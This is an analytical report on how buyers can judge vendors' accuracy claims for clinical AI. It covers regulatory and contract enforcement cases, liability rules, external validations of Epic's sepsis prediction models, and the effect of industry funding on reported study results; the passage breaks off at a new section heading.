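The public documents show how much evidence the claim needed, though they do not settle who was right. By the 3/*n* rule for clean results, someone would have had to check about 300,000 independent outputs (3 ÷ 0.00001) without finding a severe error, or about 474,000 if they found one. At two minutes each, checking 300,000 summaries would take one full-time clinician about five years (10,000 hours). Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, so it had enough to check. A buyer should have asked how many of them a clinician had compared with the patient's record.

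A hospital could not confirm such a low rate by itself, but it could easily find evidence against the claim. If the claim were true, a random sample of 1,000 summaries would have about a 1% chance of containing any severe errors. A hospital that spent 33 hours checking such a sample and found a severe error would have good reason to challenge the vendor, if its contract defined "severe" and gave it the right to audit.

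### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv Technologies sells scanners to schools, stadiums and other venues. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, sued the company in November 2024 and settled the case at the same time. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely claimed its AI would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that the scanners missed a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing. Evolv had also claimed that its scanners would cut staffing costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

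Evolv insisted its product was a "weapons detection" system, not a metal detector. As the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, points out, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction" in its complaint because the scanners detect only metal. A school could have exposed the difference between the marketing and the product by asking for a list of the weapons the warranty covered, with a detection rate for each.

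Evolv's use of university-linked testing was already in dispute. BBC News reported in 2022 that a sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi had tested the scanner and that, according to the centre's private report, it missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. With so few walk-throughs, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 61%, but even the lower rate would fall far short of detecting every weapon. The public version of the report left out the 42% result, and IPVM, a research firm that covers the security industry, alleged that Evolv had helped edit that version. Evolv has argued that publishing what its scanners miss would help attackers. That is a reasonable objection to putting the details on a website, but a school can promise confidentiality and refuse to buy without seeing the full report.

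The FTC's settlement with Evolv bars the company from making misleading claims about its scanners' performance, including, in the FTC's words, "testing, or the results of any testing". It also let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Those schools got this right more than a year after signing, and schools that signed later had to rely on the terms of their own contracts. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

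In 2025, the FTC brought another case over an accuracy figure, alleging that Workado had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when independent tests found 53% accuracy on general writing. Workado had sold the tool for all kinds of text, though the model had been trained mainly on academic writing. A buyer could have found this mismatch by comparing the training data with the intended use.

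### Medicare's enforcement of its WISeR contracts

A large public buyer can enforce terms without waiting for a regulator or a court. Since January 2026, six companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot have used AI and clinicians to review coverage requests for certain treatments. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, gave them three days to make an initial decision. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.

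EFF sued for the pilot's records, and on 27 October 2026 it published more than 800 new pages, according to Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. They include warning letters that CMS had sent within weeks of the launch. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters to four of the six companies:

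| Company and state | Date in 2026 | Problem that CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | An online portal that still didn't work by an extended deadline |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denials that raised questions |

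CMS demanded a correction plan from Innovaccer 15 days after the company missed its deadline, and threatened to withhold payment. That was much faster than the FTC's case against Evolv, which followed about a year of investigation, according to StateScoop. Genzeon accepted full responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical reviews.

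CMS was firmest about failures it could count, such as late letters and a missing portal. It later ordered Virtix to produce a correction plan too, but Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) notes that the order concerned missed deadlines, not the accuracy of the AI. To enforce an accuracy standard, an agency needs someone to review a random sample of decisions, including both approvals and denials.

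The payment terms also weaken enforcement. Companies earn a share of the savings when Medicare doesn't pay for a treatment. According to EFF, a low quality score reduces their payments by only 5% to 10%. A company that would normally earn $100 for a denial would still earn at least $90 with a poor score, and nothing if it approved the request. It loses the whole amount only if the patient appeals and wins, and many patients may not appeal.

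CMS caused some of the trouble. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software lacked some functions and that it had not fully tested the system. It proposed to approve every request automatically until the system was ready. CMS kept to its start date. A buyer that insists on using a product before it is ready gives the vendor a reasonable defence when something goes wrong.

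Hanson observes that the letters don't show whether anyone lost necessary care. Doctors and their staff told CMS of patients crying in pain during long delays, but their comments came through a feedback form, so they don't show how common such cases were. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks.

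Other buyers also could not see the warnings when they might have helped. CMS had been sending warning letters to the companies since January, but in July *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, described the order to Virtix as the agency's first acknowledgement of the pilot's failures. An insurer thinking of hiring one of the companies that spring could have learned of the letters only by asking the company or CMS. Buyers should therefore ask a vendor whether any customer has demanded a correction plan or withheld payment.

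### Doctors, hospitals and vendors

When AI contributes to an injury, the patient may have a claim against the doctor, the hospital or the vendor. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants the law to divide responsibility among them. Its October 2026 framework gives each party distinct duties and targets clauses that make others indemnify the vendor (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that doctors cannot be the barrier between AI and harm when they do not control how others build and install it (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

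In November, the association called for legislation to protect doctors who use a product as intended. Bettelheim reports that the legislation would instead hold vendors responsible for injuries, along with hospitals and insurers that require staff to use a particular product. It would also require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance.

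Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to rely on the infection alert, and the alert fails because it used an out-of-date blood result that the doctors could not see. Under the AMA's policy, the patient's claim would be against the vendor and possibly the hospital. A doctor who used the alert for a child would have a much weaker case for protection if its intended use covered only adults.

The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit if liability moved to others. Its argument about control is still good, because the vendor can correct the software and the hospital can switch it off. But shielding doctors from all liability could make them less careful, and a patient might get nothing if the vendor had no money, so the insurance requirement matters.

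The Federation of State Medical Boards places more responsibility on doctors. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that its principles would make the physician solely liable. In the same article, Glenn Cohen, a Harvard professor of health law, was surprised by the federation's emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy and install AI badly. A hospital that keeps its test results and the reasons for its decision could better defend itself against such a claim. The AMA's policy is a proposal, so for now liability depends on state law, the facts and the contract.

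### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so software makers can be liable to people injured by defects in it. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

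A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts consider how the maker presented it, among other things, so a strong safety claim in the instructions for use could help a patient's case. They also consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after release. The maker can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

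The Directive also makes it easier to prove a case about software that outsiders can't inspect. If a patient presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can contest these presumptions.

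These rights belong to injured people, so a hospital can't use the Directive to recover what it paid for an infection alert that merely works badly. It still needs a warranty for that. The maker cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to a patient, but doctors and hospitals remain liable for their own negligence under national law. A hospital that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can also become liable as a manufacturer. Before retraining an alert on its own patients' data, a hospital should get legal advice and the vendor's written agreement.

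### Small penalties and untraceable harm

Liability deters exaggeration only if the expected cost is greater than the gain. Suppose an inflated figure earns a vendor $2 million in profit and the vendor has a 5% chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed $40 million to remove the incentive. Bad publicity adds to the cost (Pieces called the Texas press release "damaging"), but a settlement without a fine will not deter every company. Audit rights help by raising the chance of detection. At 50%, a penalty of just over $4 million would be enough.

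Harm to individual patients is harder to prove than a bad error rate. On wards with 200 infected patients a year, an alert that catches the promised 90% misses 20, while one that catches 80% misses 40. The vendor's shortfall accounts for only 20 of those 40 missed infections, so without further evidence, each missed patient has about a 50% chance of being one of the extra cases. Civil courts usually require proof that a cause is more likely than not, and the patient must also show that an earlier alert would have led to treatment in time. The hospital's warranty avoids this difficulty because it requires only a count of missed patients.

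Few buyers have CMS's bargaining power. A vendor has little reason to rewrite its contract for a three-doctor practice, and the practice could hardly afford a lawsuit over the subscription. The practice could buy through a larger group that has negotiated a warranty for all its members. Otherwise, it can ask for a monthly contract instead of a three-year one, so that it can leave without proving a breach.

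## Do vendors' figures hold up elsewhere? The record of sepsis alerts

If vendors' figures usually held at new hospitals, a warranty on accuracy would matter much less. One good study or careful review by a regulator would serve every buyer, and a hospital could limit its own tests to the data connection and the staff's response. If the figures often fail to hold, a buyer needs results from its own patients or very similar ones, and a clearance based on other hospitals' records is much weaker evidence.

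Sepsis alerts offer the best evidence on whether vendors' figures hold up elsewhere, because outside researchers have tested the same commercial products many times. Most of the tests concern two models from Epic Systems, which supplies health record software to American hospitals. Epic had 41.3% of the inpatient market in 2025, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

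### Epic's first model at Michigan

Epic's first sepsis model combined a patient's age, illnesses, vital signs, test results, medicines and procedures into a score from 0 to 100, and recalculated it throughout the stay. Epic developed the model on data from three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a vendor's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alert set to fire at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

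These counts also give the positive predictive value. Of the 6,971 patients flagged, 2,552 − 1,709 = 843 had sepsis, or about 12%. Staff would have had to assess roughly eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Picking patients at random would have been right 6.6% of the time, so the model did a little less than twice as well as chance.

Doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so there were 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

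Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical" set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. Epic also said they had picked a low threshold that would suit a rapid response team but not ordinary ward staff, and that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

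The argument about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases already missed, and no threshold changes the AUROC. A score of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and Michigan's hospital committee had chosen it for live alerts (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Epic's point about tuning is better, but the advertised accuracy is not enough to justify buying a model if a hospital has to tune it to get that accuracy.

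### Who counts as having sepsis

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Doctors have no definitive test for sepsis, so every study needs a rule for who had it and when it began. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

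The first model came closer to Epic's figures when researchers used billing codes to identify sepsis. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) examined 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.73 and a positive predictive value of 44%. An Epic employee co-wrote the paper. Much of the gap between that 44% and Michigan's 12% comes from prevalence, because the billing codes identified sepsis in 18% of the Colorado stays. At Michigan's lower prevalence, the Colorado alerts would have been right about 20% of the time with the same sensitivity and specificity.

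In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the sepsis definition by keeping the model and patients the same. They ran Epic's second model silently on 198,494 visits and stays at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in the Boston area. The positive predictive values and warning times below are for alert thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

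| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Share with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A vendor could truthfully quote an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94 for the same software on the same patients, depending on which definition of sepsis it used. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC but not the best positive predictive value, because fewer than half as many patients met SEP-1 as met Sepsis-3.

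The choice of patients matters as much. About 68% of the people in this study went home from the emergency department, and a model can easily rank most of them below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, not 0.89. A hospital that wants an alert for its inpatients should ask for the AUROC among admitted patients.

### Alerts that follow the doctors' suspicions

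Suppose a doctor thinks at 10:00 that a patient looks septic and orders a lactate test and blood cultures. Those orders raise the model's score and trigger an alert at 10:15. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:00. A study would count this as 45 minutes' warning, but the alert gave the doctor no new information.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that the usual checks miss this problem. Those checks look for information from the future, such as a discharge code written after the prediction. The doctor's order was in the record at 10:15, so the model passes. Such signals can be very informative. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and records of staff activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, and came close to the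 published results of models that used full records.

Kamran and colleagues looked for this effect in Epic's first model, using data from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They evaluated the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions. They counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as a sign that doctors had begun to act.

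| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that doctors had begun to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than guessing, since random alerts would also have been right about 5% of the time. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had begun to act before the patient met the formal criteria, so this row covers the period when an alert could have helped most.

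The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is only a rough measure of how much the model relied on doctors. The model has fewer results early in a stay, and Yang and colleagues warn that cutting off later predictions also changes which patients and hours the study compares. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study, which they consider highly open to bias, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alert. The study relied on billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

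Alerts often came too late in a study of 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston that used the first model (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). The model raised alerts in 7,183 visits. The patient had sepsis at some point during the stay in 2,253 of these (31.4%), but developed it within six hours after the alert in only 550 (7.6%). Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. A salesperson could quote 31.4% as the share of alerts that were right, but the 7.6% figure is more useful to a doctor who wants a warning.

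### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different kind of model and lets hospitals retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems that had each tuned it locally (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The researchers set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

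| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Three of the four systems fell within or above that range and Michigan was just below it, so this time the vendor's figure held up well. Version 2 also beat version 1 in every system. Version 1's AUROCs on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, another sign that the 0.63 from 2021 depended on the patients and the definition as well as the software.

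Thresholds transferred much less well between hospitals than the AUROC did. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. A vendor's figure for sensitivity at a fixed threshold may therefore be wrong at a new hospital even if the AUROC is right.

Accounting for the last column of the table reduces the sensitivity further. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients had sepsis too, and the model had no usable score for them beforehand. Counting them as missed cases lowers the 60% sensitivity to about 42% at Michigan (0.60 × 0.699) and 54% at Emory.

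Staff would also see far more alerts than the positive predictive values suggest, because those values count each patient only once. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. If every high score triggered an alert, hospitals would have to answer or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

Wong and colleagues think the model works best on people who arrive with sepsis already developing. It did worse at Michigan and Oregon, which take many complex cases, and better in the systems where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. In an earlier study at nine hospitals, version 1 also performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

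Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, its AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found little or no drop before orders for cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 before the first lactate order. Their conclusion that the model did not get significantly worse before doctors recognised sepsis fits their results for cultures and antibiotics better than their result for lactate.

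Sepsis-3 counts only patients whose doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so if the alert flags an infected patient whom nobody tests or treats, the study records a false alarm. Live alerts could also make the model look better than it is, because a doctor who responds by ordering cultures and antibiotics may turn the patient into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found no significant change in sepsis rates after version 2 went live.

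In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. A hospital that already has an Epic sepsis alert should check which version it runs before relying on the newer results.

### Scoring patients or predictions

Hospitals can also run version 2 without tuning it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it this way, silently, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston and scored it in two ways.

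The researchers first gave each patient one score. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. They then judged the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

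The patient-level method is generous for two reasons. It ignores false alerts that a patient with sepsis set off more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also had few chances to reach a high score, because their median stay was less than five hours, compared with nearly a week for patients with sepsis.

Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires, to spare staff repeated interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. An early false alarm can block a later, useful alert. For example, if an alert fires at noon and the patient develops sepsis at 21:00, the noon alert is too early to count, and no other alert can fire until 20:00.

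The hourly results depend on the length of the window and are harder to relate to a decision about a patient, so they can't simply be taken as the true ones. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got much better AUROCs, from 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window. The difference may be due to local tuning, or it may arise because Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate results for each hour.

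In intensive care, the choice of scoring method had a smaller effect. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) applied a research model with an AUROC of 0.84 on American data to 40,132 admissions in Berlin. Its AUROC there was 0.67 when they scored every prediction, about the same when they used each patient's highest score, and 0.61 when they used one prediction six hours before onset. Moving the model to another country lowered its AUROC much more than any change in scoring did. A buyer comparing two products needs to know that their vendors scored them the same way.

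### A children's alert that fell short and may have helped

In *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model*, Kandaswamy, Orenstein and colleagues (2025) tested a vendor's alert in two children's emergency departments and found it less accurate than the vendor had reported. Sepsis is also much rarer in this group, at 0.34% of the 331,061 visits after the hospitals introduced the alert. At that prevalence, even with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about 3% of alerts would be correct.

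Treatment still became faster. Children with sepsis got their first dose of fluids about 17 minutes sooner and their first antibiotics about ten minutes sooner, though the antibiotic result was on the border of statistical significance. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The alert prompted staff to call a "sepsis huddle", a quick meeting about the patient, and the huddles may have helped as much as the model. Other changes over the same three years could also explain the improvement. But the study is a good reason not to reject a product only because it falls short of the vendor's figure. A hospital should ask whether the accuracy it gets is enough for the response it has planned.

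### From sepsis alerts to other products

Patel and colleagues combined outside tests of Epic's prediction tools up to August 2025, before the large studies of version 2 appeared.

| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Average AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year or so ("end of life") | 0.89 | 0.76 |
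| Missed appointments | 0.77 | about 0.62 |

One tool matched Epic's figure almost exactly, one fell slightly short, and three fell well short. Some of these comparisons are unfair to Epic. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only cancer patients, who are harder to tell apart because many are very ill. By contrast, nine of the 11 results behind the sepsis average come from the nine-hospital study of version 1, and the other two come from Michigan. The AUROCs at those nine hospitals ran from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

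An alert called Sepsis Watch performed strongly in several health systems, according to *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis treatment that describes such results as uncommon. Another review, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, found that models often did well in the settings where researchers had studied them, but that their likely performance in new populations remained uncertain.

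For sepsis alerts, a buyer should treat the vendor's AUROC as a rough guide at best and expect the threshold and the number of alerts to change from one hospital to the next. Version 2 is good evidence that a vendor can improve a poor product and then report its accuracy fairly, but weaker evidence that a finished model transfers to new hospitals, because all four health systems had retrained it on their own patients. Regulators and shared laboratories usually test one fixed version, so their tests would not measure how the model performs after each hospital has tuned it.

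This record is much weaker evidence about products that read scans or write notes. Sepsis is unusually hard to define, and sepsis models use records full of doctors' decisions. A scan of a broken bone has a clearer right answer, though the hip fracture model that learned from hospital routines shows that imaging products can take shortcuts too. The record also covers only one disease and mostly one company, so nobody can use it to calculate a standard amount by which to lower vendors' figures.

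### A study that would settle the question

A better test of transfer would need more health systems rather than more patients. Wong and colleagues measured accuracy very precisely in each of the four they studied, but four are too few to predict accuracy in a fifth with much confidence. A rough 95% prediction interval for a new system's AUROC, based on those four, runs from 0.71 to the maximum of 1. With 30 systems and the same spread between them, the interval would run from about 0.78 to 0.97, narrow enough to help a buyer.

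The researchers should choose the hospitals at random from the vendor's customers, since hospitals that volunteer probably have better data and more staff. Each hospital would run the same version with alerts hidden from staff, both as sold and after tuning. The vendor would state its expected results and thresholds beforehand. Clinicians who could not see the scores would review a sample of records, including those of patients without alerts, and judge who had sepsis and when someone could first have recognised it. The study would report results from before doctors began to act, and count alerts as staff would receive them.

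To find out whether patients benefit, the researchers would then switch the alerts on in randomly chosen hospitals and leave them hidden in the rest. About 10% of the patients with sepsis in the study by Wong and colleagues died in hospital. If an alert could cut that to 9%, a trial would need about 27,000 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would mean more than 800,000 visits and stays if sepsis were as common as in those four systems. Randomising whole hospitals would raise the number further. No single hospital could run such a trial, but more than 700 hospitals were already using version 2 in 2025, and Epic's systems record most of the data the trial would need.

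## Do financial ties change what studies report?

An Epic employee co-wrote the Colorado study, which rated Epic's first sepsis model more favourably than the Michigan team did. The two teams defined sepsis differently, and a buyer can't tell from the papers whether the employee's involvement affected the choice of definition. If financial ties regularly make reported results more favourable, buyers should give vendors' studies less weight and pay for more independent tests. If they seldom do, buyers who ignore such studies needlessly lose more than half the published evidence on some kinds of product.

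### Kinds of financial tie

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence someone's professional judgement. An author can therefore have a conflict without doing anything wrong. A hospital that is considering the invented infection alert might meet these ties:

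| Tie | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The vendor's engineers co-write a study | Authors' affiliations |
| Research grant | The vendor pays for a university's study | Funding statement, trial registration |
| Shares or options | The lead author owns part of the vendor | Competing-interests statement, company filings |
| Licence income | A university earns a royalty on each sale | Patent records, the university's licensing office |
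| Co-development | A hospital helped build the alert and owns shares in the vendor | Announcements by the hospital and the vendor |
| Reference discount | A hospital pays less and recommends the alert to others | A written question to both |
| Payment for adoption | A hospital earns money by installing the alert | A written question to both |

Cleveland Clinic is building AI tools with startups, according to Healthcare Brew. A hospital that helps build a product knows it unusually well, but it gains from good results if it also owns shares in the company. There is very little public evidence on how many hospitals own such shares or get discounts as reference customers.

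Researchers can also depend on a company without taking its money. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language technology, argues that universities are vulnerable because they need companies' data and computing power. A researcher who needs a vendor's permission to run its software is similarly dependent.

### Epic's payments to hospitals

In July 2021, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. The money came through an "honor roll" programme that Epic began in 2017, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Hospitals could earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year by using the algorithms and making other technical upgrades.

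Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that it did not charge for its sepsis model. Members had to install a sepsis prediction model, but they could use another vendor's or their own. The University of Texas case study *A.I. & Transparency* (Ethics Unwrapped, 2025) therefore goes too far in stating that Epic paid hospitals up to $1 million each to adopt its sepsis model.

The payments still make the number of customers a poor sign of quality. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law professor, told STAT that Epic's boasting about adoption rates was a problem if it was paying for adoption. Epic also defended its model with customers' results, including a 22% fall in sepsis deaths at Prisma Health. A buyer who hears such a figure should ask who did the analysis and whether the hospital received honor roll payments.

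### The buyer's own ties

Suppose a hospital's investment arm owns 5% of the company that sells the infection alert, and investors value the company at ten times its annual revenue. A contract worth $500,000 a year would add about $5 million to the company's value and $250,000 to the hospital's stake. The hospital would have that paper gain before anyone knew whether the alert worked.

Hospital staff may have financial ties to vendors too. *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Bergman, Patel and Shah, 2025) used Open Payments, a US database of payments that drug and device makers report making to clinicians and teaching hospitals. The study counted $59.3 million in non-research payments connected with AI devices to 46,315 clinicians between 2017 and 2023, an average of about $1,280 each. Nearly all the recipients got food or drink. Teaching hospitals were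 1.34 times as likely as other hospitals to have a clinician who received such a payment, after adjustment for size and other factors.

Bergman and colleagues did not study whether the payments affected purchases or research. Even so, members of an AI committee should declare any payments from vendors and shares in them, and those with a tie to a vendor should not score its product. If the hospital itself owns shares in a vendor, it should ask outside reviewers to assess the evidence.

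### Sponsorship of drug and device studies

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from drugs and conventional devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often, and their conclusions matched their results less often, so buyers should read the results before the conclusion.

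Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on blinding (hiding who got which treatment). One innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials of products they expect to succeed.

The review found too little evidence to tell whether sponsorship affects what studies report about harms. The ratio was 1.37, but its interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. A buyer checking a safety claim most needs to know whether sponsors' studies understate harm, but can learn little about that even from this large body of research.

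### Funding and results in medical AI

There is little evidence on AI itself. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) combined tests of software that looks for broken bones on X-rays. The software averaged 94% sensitivity and 86% specificity in four vendor-funded studies, compared with 89% and 90% in 11 studies without vendor funding. The researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, and the intervals overlap.

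The funded studies also don't make the products look clearly better. They reported that the products found about five more of every 100 fractures, but raised four more false alarms per 100 people without a fracture. A lower alert threshold could produce the same pattern.

Luo and Wang (2026), in *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, reviewed 14 studies of AI that detects macular degeneration, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Specificity was 96% in studies with vendor involvement and 88% in those without, which means four false alarms per 100 healthy people instead of 12. That difference is large if it is real, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and vendor involvement was one of 16 features that Luo and Wang examined, so chance could easily have produced it. Sensitivity was 93% with a vendor and 89% without, and that difference was not significant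 either.

These two reviews are consistent with funding having no effect on what AI studies report, and also with an effect as large as the one found in drug and device research.

### Which questions researchers ask

Vendors can influence the evidence before a study begins by choosing which studies to fund. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 131 studies of 36 products that analyse eye images. Manufacturers had funded or helped write about 62% of the studies. Only ten studies compared a product with a rival, and a vendor has little reason to fund a comparison that its product might lose.

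In the review by Husarek and colleagues, the only study that compared several fracture products had no vendor funding. Of the three products it tested, Rayvolve had a specificity of 70%, while the other two were above 90%. A hospital choosing among the three would learn more from this study than from separate studies by each vendor.

Financial ties do not explain every gap in the evidence. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) found 60 studies of lung screening products. None measured patients' outcomes, including the 27 that were independent of the vendor. Outcome studies are slow and expensive regardless of who funds them.

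### How researchers build the comparison

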